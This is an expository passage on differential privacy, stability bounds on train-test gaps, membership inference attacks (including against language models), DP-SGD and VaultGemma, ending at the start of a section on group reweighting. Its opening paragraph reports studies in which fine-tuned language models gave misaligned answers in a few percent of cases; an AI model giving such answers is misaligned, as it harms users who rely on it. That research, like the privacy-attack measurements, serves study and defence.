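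The rate of misaligned answers is an incomplete measure, for much the same reason as average error. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that two models with the same rate may behave badly in entirely different ways. Fine-tuning can also produce misaligned answers when the data is neither wrong nor harmful. In *Position* (2026), 5.9% of coherent responses were misaligned after fine-tuning on harmless but unusual aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% after fine-tuning on harmless but unusual scatological ones. An earlier study had reported 4.0% after fine-tuning on deliberately misaligned code.

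## How differential privacy bounds the difference between training and test behaviour

Researchers introduced differential privacy to protect the people whose records make up a data set. It limits how much each training example can influence the trained model, so it also limits the gap between training and test behaviour under the second definition, which covers every measurement on an example and the trained model.

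### Differential privacy and stability

Let S and S′ be two training sets of the same size that differ in one example, and let A be a training method that involves some randomness. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set K of possible models,

probability that A(S) is in K ≤ e^ε × (probability that A(S′) is in K) + δ.

For example, suppose a hospital trains a model on patient records with ε = 1 and δ = 0. If the hospital replaces one patient's record with someone else's, 10% of training runs produce a model that rates the patient as high-risk. With the original record, at most about 27% of runs can do so, because ε = 1 lets the probability grow by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. A nonzero δ allows a small extra difference, and developers usually set it below 1/n for n training examples. The standard private method for neural networks, DP-SGD, limits each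 example's contribution to every update and adds random noise.

Total variation stability is a simpler condition. A training method has stability Δ if changing one training example moves the distribution of trained models by at most Δ in total variation distance. This is the same as differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = Δ.

Interpolating methods, which always fit every training label, fail both conditions. Suppose a photograph has the label "animal" in S and "object" in S′. Every model trained on S then predicts "animal" for the photograph, and every model trained on S′ predicts "object". The distance between the two distributions is therefore 1, and no value of ε satisfies the definition unless δ is 1.

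### Why a stable method has a small gap

Kulynych and colleagues prove that a training method with stability Δ has a gap of at most Δ. The proof starts with n + 1 examples drawn independently from the source. Two of them are called z and z′, and the other n − 1 are called R. The model A(R, z) is trained on R and z. For a test function φ, the average on training examples is the average of φ(z; A(R, z)), since z is as representative of the training set as any other member. The average on new examples is the average of φ(z′; A(R, z)). The proof connects these two averages in two steps.

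1. Swap. Train on R and z′ instead, but still measure the result on z. Only one training example has changed, so the distribution of models moves by at most Δ. Since φ lies between 0 and 1, its average also changes by at most Δ.
2. Rename. The measurement is now φ(z; A(R, z′)), where z is new to the model. Both z and z′ are independent draws from the same source, so exchanging their names does not change the average. The result is the average of φ(z′; A(R, z)), which is the average on new examples.

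The argument works for every φ, so the gap between training and test behaviour is at most Δ. Suppose Δ is 0.05 and an adversarial attack changes the model's output on 12% of training images, averaged over training runs. The same average for new images must then be between 7% and 17%.

The proof holds for any type of model, number of parameters or loss, but the new examples must come from the same distribution as the training data, because otherwise the renaming step fails.

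The proof also covers only test functions that depend on one example at a time. Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026) note in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* that differential privacy with δ above zero gives only trivial bounds on the total variation distance between a model paired with its whole training set and a model paired with an independent set. A model can reveal very little about each of 10,000 examples and still make it easy to recognize the set as a whole.

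### From ε and δ to a bound on the gap

To turn ε and δ into a value of Δ, Kulynych and colleagues treat the problem as a guessing game. Someone sees a trained model and guesses whether its training set was S or S′. Let K be the set of models for which they guess S′. Let a be the probability of a wrong guess when the training set was S, and b the probability when it was S′. Applying the definition of differential privacy to K, and then to all the models outside K, gives

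1 − b ≤ e^ε a + δ,

1 − a ≤ e^ε b + δ.

Adding the two lines and rearranging gives a + b ≥ 2(1 − δ)/(e^ε + 1). The total variation distance equals 1 minus the smallest possible value of a + b, so

Δ = (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1).

Two older bounds are weaker. One follows directly from the definition of differential privacy, because e^ε p + δ exceeds a probability p by at most e^ε − 1 + δ. The other uses conditional mutual information, which pairs each training example with a fresh one and measures how much the model reveals about which of the two was in the training set. Steinke and Zakynthinou showed that the gap is at most √(2I/n), where I is this information. They also showed that I is at most nε²/2 when δ is zero, so the gap is then at most ε.

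| ε, with δ near 0 | Direct bound, e^ε − 1 + δ | Information bound, ε | Guessing-game bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1.72 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 6.39 | 2 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 2,980 | 8 | 0.999 |

No gap can exceed 1, so the direct bound is useless when ε is above 0.69, and the information bound is useless when ε is 1 or more. For small ε, the guessing-game bound is about ε/2, which is half of either older bound.

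*Picture the Epsilon* (2026) derives the same bound and also inverts it to get a lower bound on ε. With δ = 0, if the distance between the two distributions is d, then ε must be at least ln((1 + d)/(1 − d)). A method with d = 0.30 must therefore have an ε of at least 0.62.

The formula for stability cannot be improved without more information about the method. Suppose the data set is a single yes-or-no answer, and the model is a copy of it that is correct with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and reversed otherwise. This procedure, called randomized response, is ε-differentially private, and its distance equals the bound. But its gap can be smaller than its distance. At ε = 1, the copy matches the training answer 73% of the time and, if yes and no are equally common in the source, a new answer 50% of the time. The gap is then 0.23, half of the 0.46 that the formula allows.

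### The objection that the bound is too weak in practice

At ε = 8, the formula allows a gap of 0.999, which is almost no restriction. Kulynych and colleagues trained models on CelebA with ε between 2 and 12, and the theorem seems to guarantee very little for such models.

The bound is weak partly because it describes a method by a single pair (ε, δ). Many methods satisfy the same pair, and the formula gives the largest distance any of them could have. DP-SGD satisfies a whole curve of guarantees, with a smaller δ for each larger ε, and this curve restricts the distance much more. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) proposes summarizing the curve with one number, μ.

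A method satisfies Gaussian differential privacy with parameter μ if the guessing game is at least as hard as the following one. Someone sees one draw from a normal distribution with variance 1 and guesses whether its mean is 0 or μ. To minimize the sum of the two error probabilities, they should guess μ whenever the draw is above μ/2. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a normal draw with mean 0 is below t. Each kind of error then has probability 1 − Φ(μ/2), so

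Δ = 2Φ(μ/2) − 1.

For a method whose curve is exactly Gaussian, ε and δ are related by

δ = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ).

Kulynych and colleagues set δ to 1/(2n), which is about 3 × 10⁻⁶ for CelebA's 162,770 training images. Solving the equation with ε = 2 gives μ ≈ 0.47, and therefore Δ ≈ 0.19.

| ε, with δ = 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Bound from the pair alone | μ | Bound from the Gaussian curve |
|---|---|---|---|
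| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 0.999 | 1.59 | 0.57 |

The last column assumes that the method's privacy curve is Gaussian, which the pair (ε, δ) does not guarantee. For example, randomized response with ε = 2 has a distance of 0.76, not 0.19. The assumption is accurate for DP-SGD. Gomez and colleagues measured how closely different summaries matched the exact privacy curve of one large image classifier. The Gaussian summary was off by 0.10% and the (ε, δ) pair by 21.70%. On the exact curve, an attacker who wrongly accuses 10% of non-members can detect at most 61% of the training set's members, while the pair alone would allow 99.95%. If the curve is Gaussian, these figures correspond to gap bounds of about 0.56 and 0.999.

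The bound also depends on how a developer computes μ. The traditional calculation for DP-SGD is exact only in the limit of very many training steps, and Gomez and colleagues warn that it makes training look more private than it is. They compute the exact curve numerically and choose the smallest μ whose guarantee holds along the whole curve. An ε of 2 from the traditional calculation could therefore correspond to a gap bound somewhat above 0.19.

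The bound also depends on what counts as changing one example. The proof replaces one example with another, but many privacy analyses, including part of the one by Kulynych and colleagues, compare a data set with the same set plus one more example. Under that definition, a replacement takes two changes, a removal and an addition. This can double μ, which would raise the bound at ε = 2 from 0.19 to about 0.36.

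The Gaussian calculation is therefore a good answer to the objection when ε is 1 or 2, but only a partial one when ε is 8, because a gap of 0.57 would still be very large. Both columns give upper limits, and a particular model's actual gap may be much smaller.

None of these bounds improves with more data. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) derives bounds for private methods on discrete data, where an example can take only certain values. Its bounds shrink to zero as the training set grows, even if ε stays the same. They are probably of little use for photographs, which are technically discrete but have far more possible values than any training set has examples.

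### What an average guarantee misses

The theorem concerns averages over many training runs, which can hide what happens in the single run that a developer usually makes.

Kulynych and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial training method for a task with two labels. In half of its runs, the classifier gets every training label right, and in the other half it gets every one wrong. Either way, it does no better than chance on new inputs, so the average training error and the average test error are both 50%. The gap is exactly zero, which means that every other test function of a single example and the model also has the same average on training and test data. But a developer who ran the method once could see a perfect training score and still have a useless classifier.

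In every run of this method, training and test error differ by 50 percentage points. The differences cancel because half are positive and half are negative. Strong distributional generalization prevents such cancellation by taking the absolute value in each run before averaging:

average over training runs of | average of φ on the training set − average of φ on new examples | ≤ Δ, for every φ.

The artificial method has a strong gap of 0.5. A stable method with enough data must have a smaller one. Kulynych and colleagues prove that a method with stability Δ has a strong gap of at most 4Δ when the training set has at least 2/Δ² examples. With Δ = 0.05, for instance, 800 examples guarantee a strong gap of at most 0.2.

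The proof turns all the differences positive and then uses the original theorem:

1. Train a model and compute the average of φ on its training set, with a little random noise added.
2. If the result is below the average on new examples, turn the test upside down, so that high values become low and low values become high.
3. Changing one training example moves the average in step 1 by at most 1/n. The noise hides this change well enough that the whole procedure has stability 2Δ.
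4. By the original theorem, the average difference for the adjusted test is at most 2Δ.
5. The noise sometimes causes a wrong decision in step 2, but only when the difference was tiny. Allowing for these cases at most doubles the bound, to 4Δ.

So with more than about 130 training examples, the artificial method cannot have a stability much below one eighth. Its zero gap therefore does not come from privacy or stability.

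A small strong gap also means that large differences are rare. If the strong gap is 0.02, the difference can exceed 0.2 in at most 10% of runs, because otherwise the average difference would exceed 0.02.

A method satisfies robust generalization with parameters γ and η if, for every test function, the training and test averages differ by more than γ in at most a fraction η of runs. This implies a strong gap of at most γ + η. Earlier research showed that (ε, δ)-differential privacy gives a γ proportional to ε and an η proportional to δ, if the training set size n is at least on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε².

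Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia (2026), in *From Privacy to Generalization*, give explicit constants for a related result. Consider any event that involves a model and a data set, such as "the average of φ on the data set is far from its average on new examples". If the data set is independent of the model, this event is very unlikely when n is large. The question is how much more likely it becomes when the data set is the one on which the model was trained. For δ = 0, the probability is at most e^I times as high, plus a chosen allowance β, where

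I = nε²/8 + ε√((n/2) ln(1/β)).

For an independent data set, a standard inequality limits the probability of a difference above η to 2e^(−2nη²). If n = 10,000, ε = 0.1 and β = 0.01, then I ≈ 27.7 and the probability of a difference above 0.041 is less than 2%. This bound of 0.041 is tighter than the bound of 0.05 on the average difference, even though it applies to single runs. As n grows, the bound approaches ε/4, half of what the guessing-game formula gives for small ε.

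The result is much weaker when δ is above zero. Lampert and colleagues prove that no finite bound of this kind exists if β is smaller than nδ. With δ = 1/(2n), the value used for CelebA, nδ is 0.5, so the guarantee could fail in half of all runs. A high-probability bound by Liu and colleagues has a similar problem because it includes a constant times n√(δ/ε), and for CelebA this factor is about 400 at ε = 0.5. A useful bound would need a far smaller δ.

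One way around this is to analyse the noise in the training method instead of starting from ε and δ. Lampert and colleagues do this for a version of DP-SGD that uses each example in only one batch, and obtain informative high-probability bounds on the error of networks with up to 13 million parameters. The bounds use a DP-SGD model as a reference point, and the final model can be a different one that learned more from the data.

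### Small groups and calibration

The basic theorem gives a poor bound for small groups. To measure a group's error rate, one can use a test function that returns 1 if an example belongs to the group and the model gets it wrong, and 0 otherwise. The theorem bounds the difference between this function's training and test averages by Δ, but those averages are over the whole data set, so the bound on the difference in the group's own error rate is Δ divided by the group's share of the data. For a group that makes up 1% of the data, Δ = 0.05 gives a bound of 0.05/0.01 = 5, which is useless because two error rates can't differ by more than 1.

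Stability gives a better result. Any test function's average on the group's training members differs from its average on new members of the group by at most Δ, whatever the group's size. The proof takes both z and z′ from the group and leaves the rest of the training set unchanged. The swap still changes only one example, so it shifts the test function's average by at most Δ, and the renaming step works because z and z′ come from the same part of the source. Kulynych and colleagues state this result for training sets that include at least one member of the group.

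This is again an average over training runs. If a group has five members in the training set, its training error can only be 0%, 20%, 40% and so on, and a single run may give a very misleading figure.

The bound on calibration requires the strong version of the gap. For a classifier that outputs a probability for one of two labels, calibration error is calculated by sorting the outputs into bins of width τ, finding the difference between the outputs and the labels in each bin, and adding up the absolute values. Kulynych and colleagues prove that a strong gap of Δ limits the expected difference between training and test calibration errors to Δ/τ, because there are about 1/τ bins and each can contribute up to Δ.

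This bound is useful in practice only when privacy is very strong. With ten bins and a strong gap of 4 times the stability, the bound is 40 times the stability. To guarantee a difference in calibration error of at most 0.1, we need a stability of at most 0.0025, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.005 when δ is zero. At ε = 0.1 the bound is 2, which is too large to be useful.

### Small gaps without privacy

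Stability is enough for a small gap, and it is a weaker condition than privacy in the usual sense. For example, suppose a method ignores the task and publishes one training example, chosen at random from n. Changing one example changes the output with probability 1/n, so the stability is 1/n and the gap is at most 1/n. With a million examples the gap is negligible, but the method always exposes somebody's record. Under the definition, it needs a δ of at least 1/n. For this reason, *Picture the Epsilon* warns that a small total variation distance does not prove differential privacy.

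Even stability is not necessary for a method to behave alike on training and test data. Suppose the data are 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and the "model" is the exact number of heads. Changing one toss from heads to tails always changes the count, so the stability is 1, the worst possible value. The method is also not private at any ε. Yet the count reveals almost nothing about whether a particular toss was in the data. The share of heads among the training tosses typically differs from one half by about 0.4 percentage points, and the gap over all test functions is only 0.004.

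Averaging many models can also make predictions stable without privacy. Barber and Samworth (2026), in *Algorithmic stability via ensembling*, study bagging, which trains a model on each of many random subsets of the data and averages their outputs. They measure how much one averaged output, a number between 0 and 1, changes when someone deletes a randomly chosen training example. If each subset includes any given example with probability p, the mean squared change is at most

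p/(4(n − 1)(1 − p)).

This holds for any underlying training method, including one that memorizes its data. With 1,000 examples and subsets of half the data, the bound on the mean squared change is 0.00025, so the typical change is at most 1.6 percentage points. Using total variation distance gives a much weaker bound. Deleting an example moves the distribution of random subsets by p, so the mean squared change could be as large as p² = 0.25, a typical change of 50 percentage points, and this bound does not improve with more data.

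Bagging does not guarantee a small gap between training and test behaviour, even when predictions on new inputs are stable. The result concerns the output on a fixed input as the deleted example varies, so it does not limit how much the output on a training example depends on that example's own label. If half of the models saw a mislabelled cat in training and fitted its label, the ensemble's average output for that cat can differ greatly from its output for a new cat.

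Proofs of stability are valuable because experiments can rarely replace them. Barber and Samworth cite earlier results showing that no test can certify the stability of an arbitrary training method when data are limited. Differential privacy guarantees stability through the design of the training method, so a developer does not need to test for it.

Adding more privacy noise does not always reduce the difference between training and test performance. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that several participants train together. Each participant computes an update from its own data, adds noise for privacy, and sends the result to a central server. Some participants may be corrupted and send arbitrary updates. To defend against this, the server leaves out a fixed number of updates,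 chosen so that the remaining ones are as close together as possible.

Noise then has two opposing effects. It spreads out the honest updates, so a corrupted participant can send a more harmful update without standing out. But the worst attack in the analysis also requires the corrupted participants to work out whether a particular example is in the honest participants' data, so that they can make the model depend strongly on it. With enough noise, they can't tell. The bound on the difference between training and test loss grows in proportion to the noise when privacy is weak, and shrinks in inverse proportion to it when privacy is strong. The first effect disappears when there are no corrupted participants.

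Boudou and colleagues tested this with seven participants, one of them corrupted, who each held 200 examples. For simple classifiers on artificial data and on MNIST, the difference between training and test loss rose and then fell as noise increased, as the theory predicts. A small network on CIFAR-10, to which the theory does not apply, showed a similar but less regular pattern. The initial rise is consistent with the theorem, which gives only an upper limit on the difference. This limit falls steadily as privacy gets stronger, but under weak privacy it is so loose that the actual difference can still rise. Boudou and colleagues think that most practical privacy levels are in this weak range.

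## Measuring the difference in practice, with and without private training

Differential privacy limits the gap between training and test behaviour, but it does not give the gap's actual size for a particular training method, and no experiment can determine that exactly. An exact calculation would compare two probability distributions over pairs of an example and a full set of model parameters. An image network has millions of parameters, and each new sample of them requires another training run.

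A lower limit on the gap is much easier to find. The gap is at least as large as the difference for any single test function, so researchers try a finite set of functions and take the largest difference. This method can show that a gap is large but never that it is small, because a function nobody tried may give a larger difference.

The choice of function must not depend on the training set. Otherwise, the function could return 1 for every photograph in that set and 0 for every other photograph. It would then average 1 on training data and 0 on new data, even for a model that labels every photograph "animal", whose true gap is zero.

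### Membership inference as a measurement

In the standard membership inference test, an attacker receives a trained model and one example, which is equally likely to come from the training set or to be a new draw from the same source. The attacker guesses which. The attack's advantage is its true-positive rate (the share of training examples it identifies correctly) minus its false-positive rate (the share of new examples it mistakes for training examples).

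Let K be the set of all pairs of an example and a model for which the attack answers "member". Then

advantage = probability of K if the example is a member − probability of K if it is new.

The best attack chooses K to maximize this difference, and the maximum is by definition the total variation distance between the two distributions. The best attack with access to the example and the model therefore has an advantage exactly equal to the gap Δ, as Kulynych and colleagues prove in *Disparate Vulnerability*.

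Every real attack is therefore a test function, and its advantage is a lower bound on Δ. For the idealized cat network, an attacker could answer "member" whenever the output matches the recorded label. Among cats, the attack's advantage would equal this test's gap of 0.42.

The equality also holds for attackers who see less. If an attacker sees only the model's loss on the example, the best advantage is the total variation distance between the distributions of the loss on training data and on new data. If the attacker sees only whether the model was right, the best advantage is the difference between training and test error. A model with equal training and test error is safe from an attacker who sees only whether it was right, but not necessarily from one who sees the loss. Stopping every attack based on a given measurement requires that measurement to have the same distribution on training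 data and new data.

The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, is among the strongest known. To test one example, the attacker does the following:

1. Train many models on data from the same source, some with the example and some without it.
2. Record how confident each model is in the example's correct label.
3. Fit one bell curve to the confidence of the models that saw the example and another to the rest.
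4. Answer "member" if the target model's confidence is sufficiently more likely under the first curve.

Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, ran this attack with 256 comparison models on three image collections and a set of purchase records. Ordinary measures against overfitting, such as data augmentation and weight decay, weakened the attack considerably without harming accuracy. Starting from a pretrained network weakened it further. The attack's success was closely related to the ratio of test loss to training loss, which a developer can calculate without running it.

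They also object that researchers usually assume equal numbers of members and non-members. Suppose an attack correctly flags 10% of members and wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members. If half of all candidates are members, 99% of those it flags are members, but this falls to about 50% if only one candidate in a hundred is a member. The proportion of members therefore affects what an attacker can conclude about one person. It does not affect the use of attacks to measure the gap, because neither of the two rates depends on it.

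### Groups that are easier to attack

An attack's overall advantage can be small even when one group is vulnerable. If the advantage is 0.4 on a group that makes up 5% of the data and zero on everyone else, the overall advantage is only 0.02.

Kulynych and colleagues show that the equality holds within each group if the attacker knows which group the example belongs to. An attacker who doesn't know the group can do no better. To protect every group, a measurement must therefore have the same distribution for members and non-members within each group. Two groups are equally vulnerable to the best informed attackers only if their gaps are equal.

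They tested this on models that predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and on models that predicted high charges from Texas hospital records. They trained 200 models of each type, each on a random half of the data. The attack classified a record as a member when its loss was below the model's average training loss, with a separate threshold for each racial group.

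| Data | Model | Test accuracy | Train-test difference in accuracy | Attack advantage | Significant group differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | Logistic regression | 84.0% | 0.1 points | 0.1 points | No |
| Census | Neural network, 32 units | 84.1% | 1.3 points | 1.1 points | Yes |
| Census | Private regression, ε = 1 | 78.0% | 0.1 points | 0.1 points | No |
| Census | Private regression, ε = 10 | 83.2% | 0.1 points | 0.1 points | No |
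| Hospital | Logistic regression | 78.3% | 1.5 points | 1.4 points | No |
| Hospital | Neural network, 32 units | 86.4% | 6.9 points | 6.6 points | Yes |
| Hospital | Private regression, ε = 1 | 61.8% | 0.0 points | 0.1 points | No |
| Hospital | Private regression, ε = 10 | 71.1% | 0.4 points | 0.5 points | No |

For both neural networks, the difference in accuracy is larger than the attack's advantage. An attacker who answered "member" whenever the model was right would have done slightly better, so the advantages in the table underestimate the gap. For the private models, the advantages are also far below the theoretical limits, which are 46 points at ε = 1 and almost 100 at ε = 10.

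On the census data, vulnerability to the attack differed significantly between groups even for a network with 8 units, where the attack's overall advantage was only 0.4 points. The differences mostly involved two small groups. In experiments with artificial data, vulnerability was also more unequal when one group had fewer training examples, though a small inequality sometimes remained when the groups were the same size.

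Small groups are also the hardest to measure. Kulynych and colleagues tested several attacks on a classifier that did not depend on its training data, so the true advantage was zero. One attack chose the loss threshold that best separated the model's training examples from new ones. For a group of 50 examples, the measured advantage was about 4 points because the threshold had fitted chance differences in the sample, which are larger in smaller samples. Using the average training loss as the threshold avoided this error.

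Fairness constraints do not reliably reduce this inequality. Making a model's outputs similar across groups limits the inequality for attackers who see only those outputs, as long as the similarity carries over to new data, but it does not guarantee a limit for attackers who see the loss. In the hospital data, a constraint of this kind produced significant differences between groups that were absent with ordinary logistic regression.

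### One step of DP-SGD

Private training of neural networks usually relies on DP-SGD. One step goes as follows:

1. Sample. Each training example enters the batch independently with a small probability p.
2. Clip. Compute the gradient g for each example in the batch separately, and multiply it by min(1, C/‖g‖). This shortens any gradient longer than C to length C and leaves the others unchanged.
3. Add noise. Sum the clipped gradients, add an independent normal draw with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by the expected batch size.
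4. Update. Move the parameters a small distance in the direction opposite to the result.

Sampling helps because an example has no influence on a step that leaves it out, and nobody who sees the final model knows which steps used it. When ε is small, sampling multiplies a step's ε by roughly p. The ε of the whole run still grows with the number of steps.

Clipping limits how far any example can move the sum. If C = 1 and a batch contains gradients of lengths 0.5, 1 and 20, the third makes up 93% of the total length before clipping and 40% afterwards. Clipping also biases the updates. Examples that the model fits badly tend to have long gradients, so clipping weakens the corrections from rare or difficult inputs the most.

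The noise hides the influence that remains after clipping, since even a short gradient could otherwise leave a detectable trace. Clipping is still necessary because one very long gradient could stand out from any fixed amount of noise. Noise makes each update less accurate, which slows learning and usually lowers the final accuracy. Larger batches reduce this effect because dividing by the batch size shrinks the noise along with the sum of the gradients.

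### Measured differences on CelebA

In *What You See is What You Get*, Kulynych and colleagues used DP-SGD to train networks that predict whether a person in a CelebA photograph has blond hair. They divided the photographs into four groups by hair colour and sex and measured the train-test difference in worst-group accuracy. The difference grew with ε, as one would expect if privacy controls it.

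The next table compares ordinary SGD with DP-SGD in a single setting, without weight decay or early stopping.

| Group | Training images | SGD, train | SGD, test | DP-SGD, train | DP-SGD, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, not blond | 71,629 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 98% |
| Men, not blond | 66,874 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Women, blond | 22,880 | 100% | 80% | 80% | 74% |
| Men, blond | 1,387 | 99% | 42% | 41% | 29% |

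For blond men, DP-SGD reduced the difference between training and test accuracy from 57 points to 12. This happened because training accuracy fell sharply, and test accuracy fell too. A developer who looked only at the training data would have seen almost no problem with the ordinary SGD model but a clear one with the DP-SGD model, although the DP-SGD model was worse.

The 12-point figure is a rough estimate. The test set contains only 180 blond men, so chance alone could shift the figure by about 7 points in either direction.

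Strictly, the worst-group difference is a lower limit on stability, although Kulynych and colleagues describe it as a lower limit on the gap. Stability limits each group's difference directly, while the gap is an average over the whole data set. Blond men are 0.85% of the training images, so their 57-point difference under ordinary SGD shows only that the gap is at least 0.57 × 0.0085 ≈ 0.005. The difference in overall error gives a better lower limit of about 0.05.

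The table does not give an ε for the DP-SGD run. The paper's main CelebA comparisons used values of 2 and above, and even at ε = 2 the limit on stability is 0.19 if the privacy curve is Gaussian. The measured difference of 0.12 is below that limit, but it comes from one test function, and an attack designed to detect members of the training set might find a larger difference.

Like private training, stronger weight decay and shorter training brought worst-group accuracy on training and test data closer together in the same paper's appendix. In further runs on three image datasets, the difference sometimes began to widen very early, and test accuracy for the worst group fluctuated greatly from one pass through the data to the next. Developers who rely on early stopping therefore need separate validation data to choose when to stop. Weight decay also doesn't guarantee a general limit on the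 gap, so a small difference in group accuracy does not rule out a large difference in another measure, such as the loss.

### Membership inference against language models

Developers usually train large language models on an enormous amount of text and use most of it only once or a few times, so a single document might leave little trace. Early studies still reported successful attacks, but many of those results came from a flaw in the tests. The WikiMIA benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from 2023 or later as non-members. A simple classifier given only the words of an article, without access to the model, learned to tell old articles from new ones. It identified 94.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%, better than the best attack on the benchmark.

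*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed this flaw by using a model saved partway through training. Text the model had already been trained on served as members, and text scheduled for later in training served as non-members. Since the developers had shuffled the text, both came from the same distribution. The researchers tested six published attacks on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They report each attack's AUC, the probability that it gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing. All the results were between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly better than chance.

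These attacks do not train comparison models, so their failure could mean either that the gap is tiny or that the attacks are weak. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters so they could run LiRA, which clearly beat guessing.

An AUC also implies a lower limit on the gap. If J is the largest advantage at any threshold, the true-positive rate never exceeds the false-positive rate plus J. The AUC is then at most 1 − (1 − J)²/2, and rearranging gives

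J ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUC)).

| Parameters | Training | AUC | Implied lower limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 million | One pass | 0.699 | 0.22 |
| 1,018 million | One pass | 0.553 | 0.05 |
| 44 million | One pass | 0.620 | 0.13 |
| 44 million | Two passes over half the data | 0.744 | 0.28 |
| 140 million | Ten passes | 0.797 | 0.36 |

Repetition widened the gap. Larger models were more vulnerable when the data set was fixed, but Hayes and colleagues found no steady trend when they gave larger models proportionally more text.

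Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came closer to measuring stability itself, which concerns the effect of changing one training example. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open model, in the original order, but replaced a small part of the text. The replacement text was one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs, chosen by coin flip. They compared the resulting model with the officially released one, which had seen neither document in each pair.

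The average probability per token rose by about 2% more for documents that appeared once in training than for their held-out partners. Comparing the two models' scores gave an AUC of 0.767, but the method identified only 3.8% of training documents at a false-positive rate of 1%. Individual documents vary too much for such a small effect to identify them. This variation averages out across a collection, and 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the chosen documents. For scientific papers, the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, and the method identified most papers once they had appeared in training four to eight times.

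Scientific papers that neither model had trained on also became more probable, by about 4% per token, because the new run included more scientific papers. Without the matched partners, this general improvement would have looked like evidence of membership in the training set.

### A privately trained language model

VaultGemma is a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained with DP-SGD from the start. Sinha, Mesnard, McKenna and colleagues (2025) report in *VaultGemma* a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The guarantee applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens, not to people or documents. A long document can fill several sequences, and the training data could include up to seven copies of a document, each counted separately. By the standard rule for groups of examples, seven copies of a sequence have a combined ε of up to 14, which is very weak protection.

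For a single sequence, the limit on stability from ε and δ alone is 0.76. A Gaussian privacy curve through the same values would give a limit of about 0.13. Both are above the lower limit of 0.05 for the ordinary billion-parameter model that Hayes and colleagues attacked. This suggests that one pass over a large data set may already keep the average gap fairly small. Private training adds a guarantee for every sequence, including unusual ones that an average would hide.

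Sinha and colleagues also tested for memorization. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it reproduced the next 50, exactly or with small changes. They found no memorized passages, whereas every non-private Gemma model they tested reproduced some. This does not show that the gap is small, because a model can reveal membership without reproducing text. For one of Hayes and colleagues' models, LiRA ranked passages by how likely they were to be members, and 713 of the top 1,000 were. Extracting even the easiest of them with a 90% chance of success would have taken about 230,000 attempts.

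Private training made VaultGemma much less capable. The table compares it with a non-private Gemma model of the same size and with GPT-2, from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Privacy explains only part of the difference, because Gemma 3 is a later generation and VaultGemma used Gemma 2's data and older recipe. VaultGemma's training also required batches of about 518,000 sequences. At that size, the total length of the noise in each update was about 4% of C. With the same noise setting and a batch of 16, it would have been more than 1,000 times C and would have drowned out the gradients. According to Google Research's *VaultGemma* announcement (2025), the noise also makes training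 less stable and increases the computation required.

Private training seems to affect factual knowledge in particular. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that VaultGemma wrote less accurate encyclopedia articles than non-private Gemma models. In a more controlled experiment, they fine-tuned the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI subjects that were mostly too recent for its original training data. The model then wrote its own articles on the AI subjects, and an automated checker compared their claims with the real articles.

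| Fine-tuning | Claims supported |
|---|---|
| None | 32.9% |
| Non-private | 37.7% |
| Private, ε = 16 | 33.8% |
| Private, ε = 8 | 31.6% |

The difference between non-private training and ε = 16 was not statistically significant on these articles, but the difference at ε = 8 was. Private training also spread the model's probability over more possible next tokens, so false continuations could appear more often. In a separate test, a private model learned a fact only if it recurred several times in the training data, and under stricter privacy the model did not learn it even at the highest frequencies tested. DP-SGD limits what a model can learn from any one sequence, including both private details and facts that appear nowhere else.

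## Reweighting groups to raise worst-group accuracy

Private training greatly reduces accuracy, so it is a poor choice for a developer with no sensitive data to protect. That developer may still care about worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate. For hair colour in CelebA, this group is usually blond men, who appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. A classifier that labelled every man "not blond" would mislabel fewer than 1% of the images as a result, so ordinary training does little to discourage this shortcut.

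### Three ways to give a small group more influence

Suppose the training set has n examples in m groups, with n_g examples in group g. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each example by a weight and minimizes the average of

w_g × loss, where w_g = n/(m × n_g).

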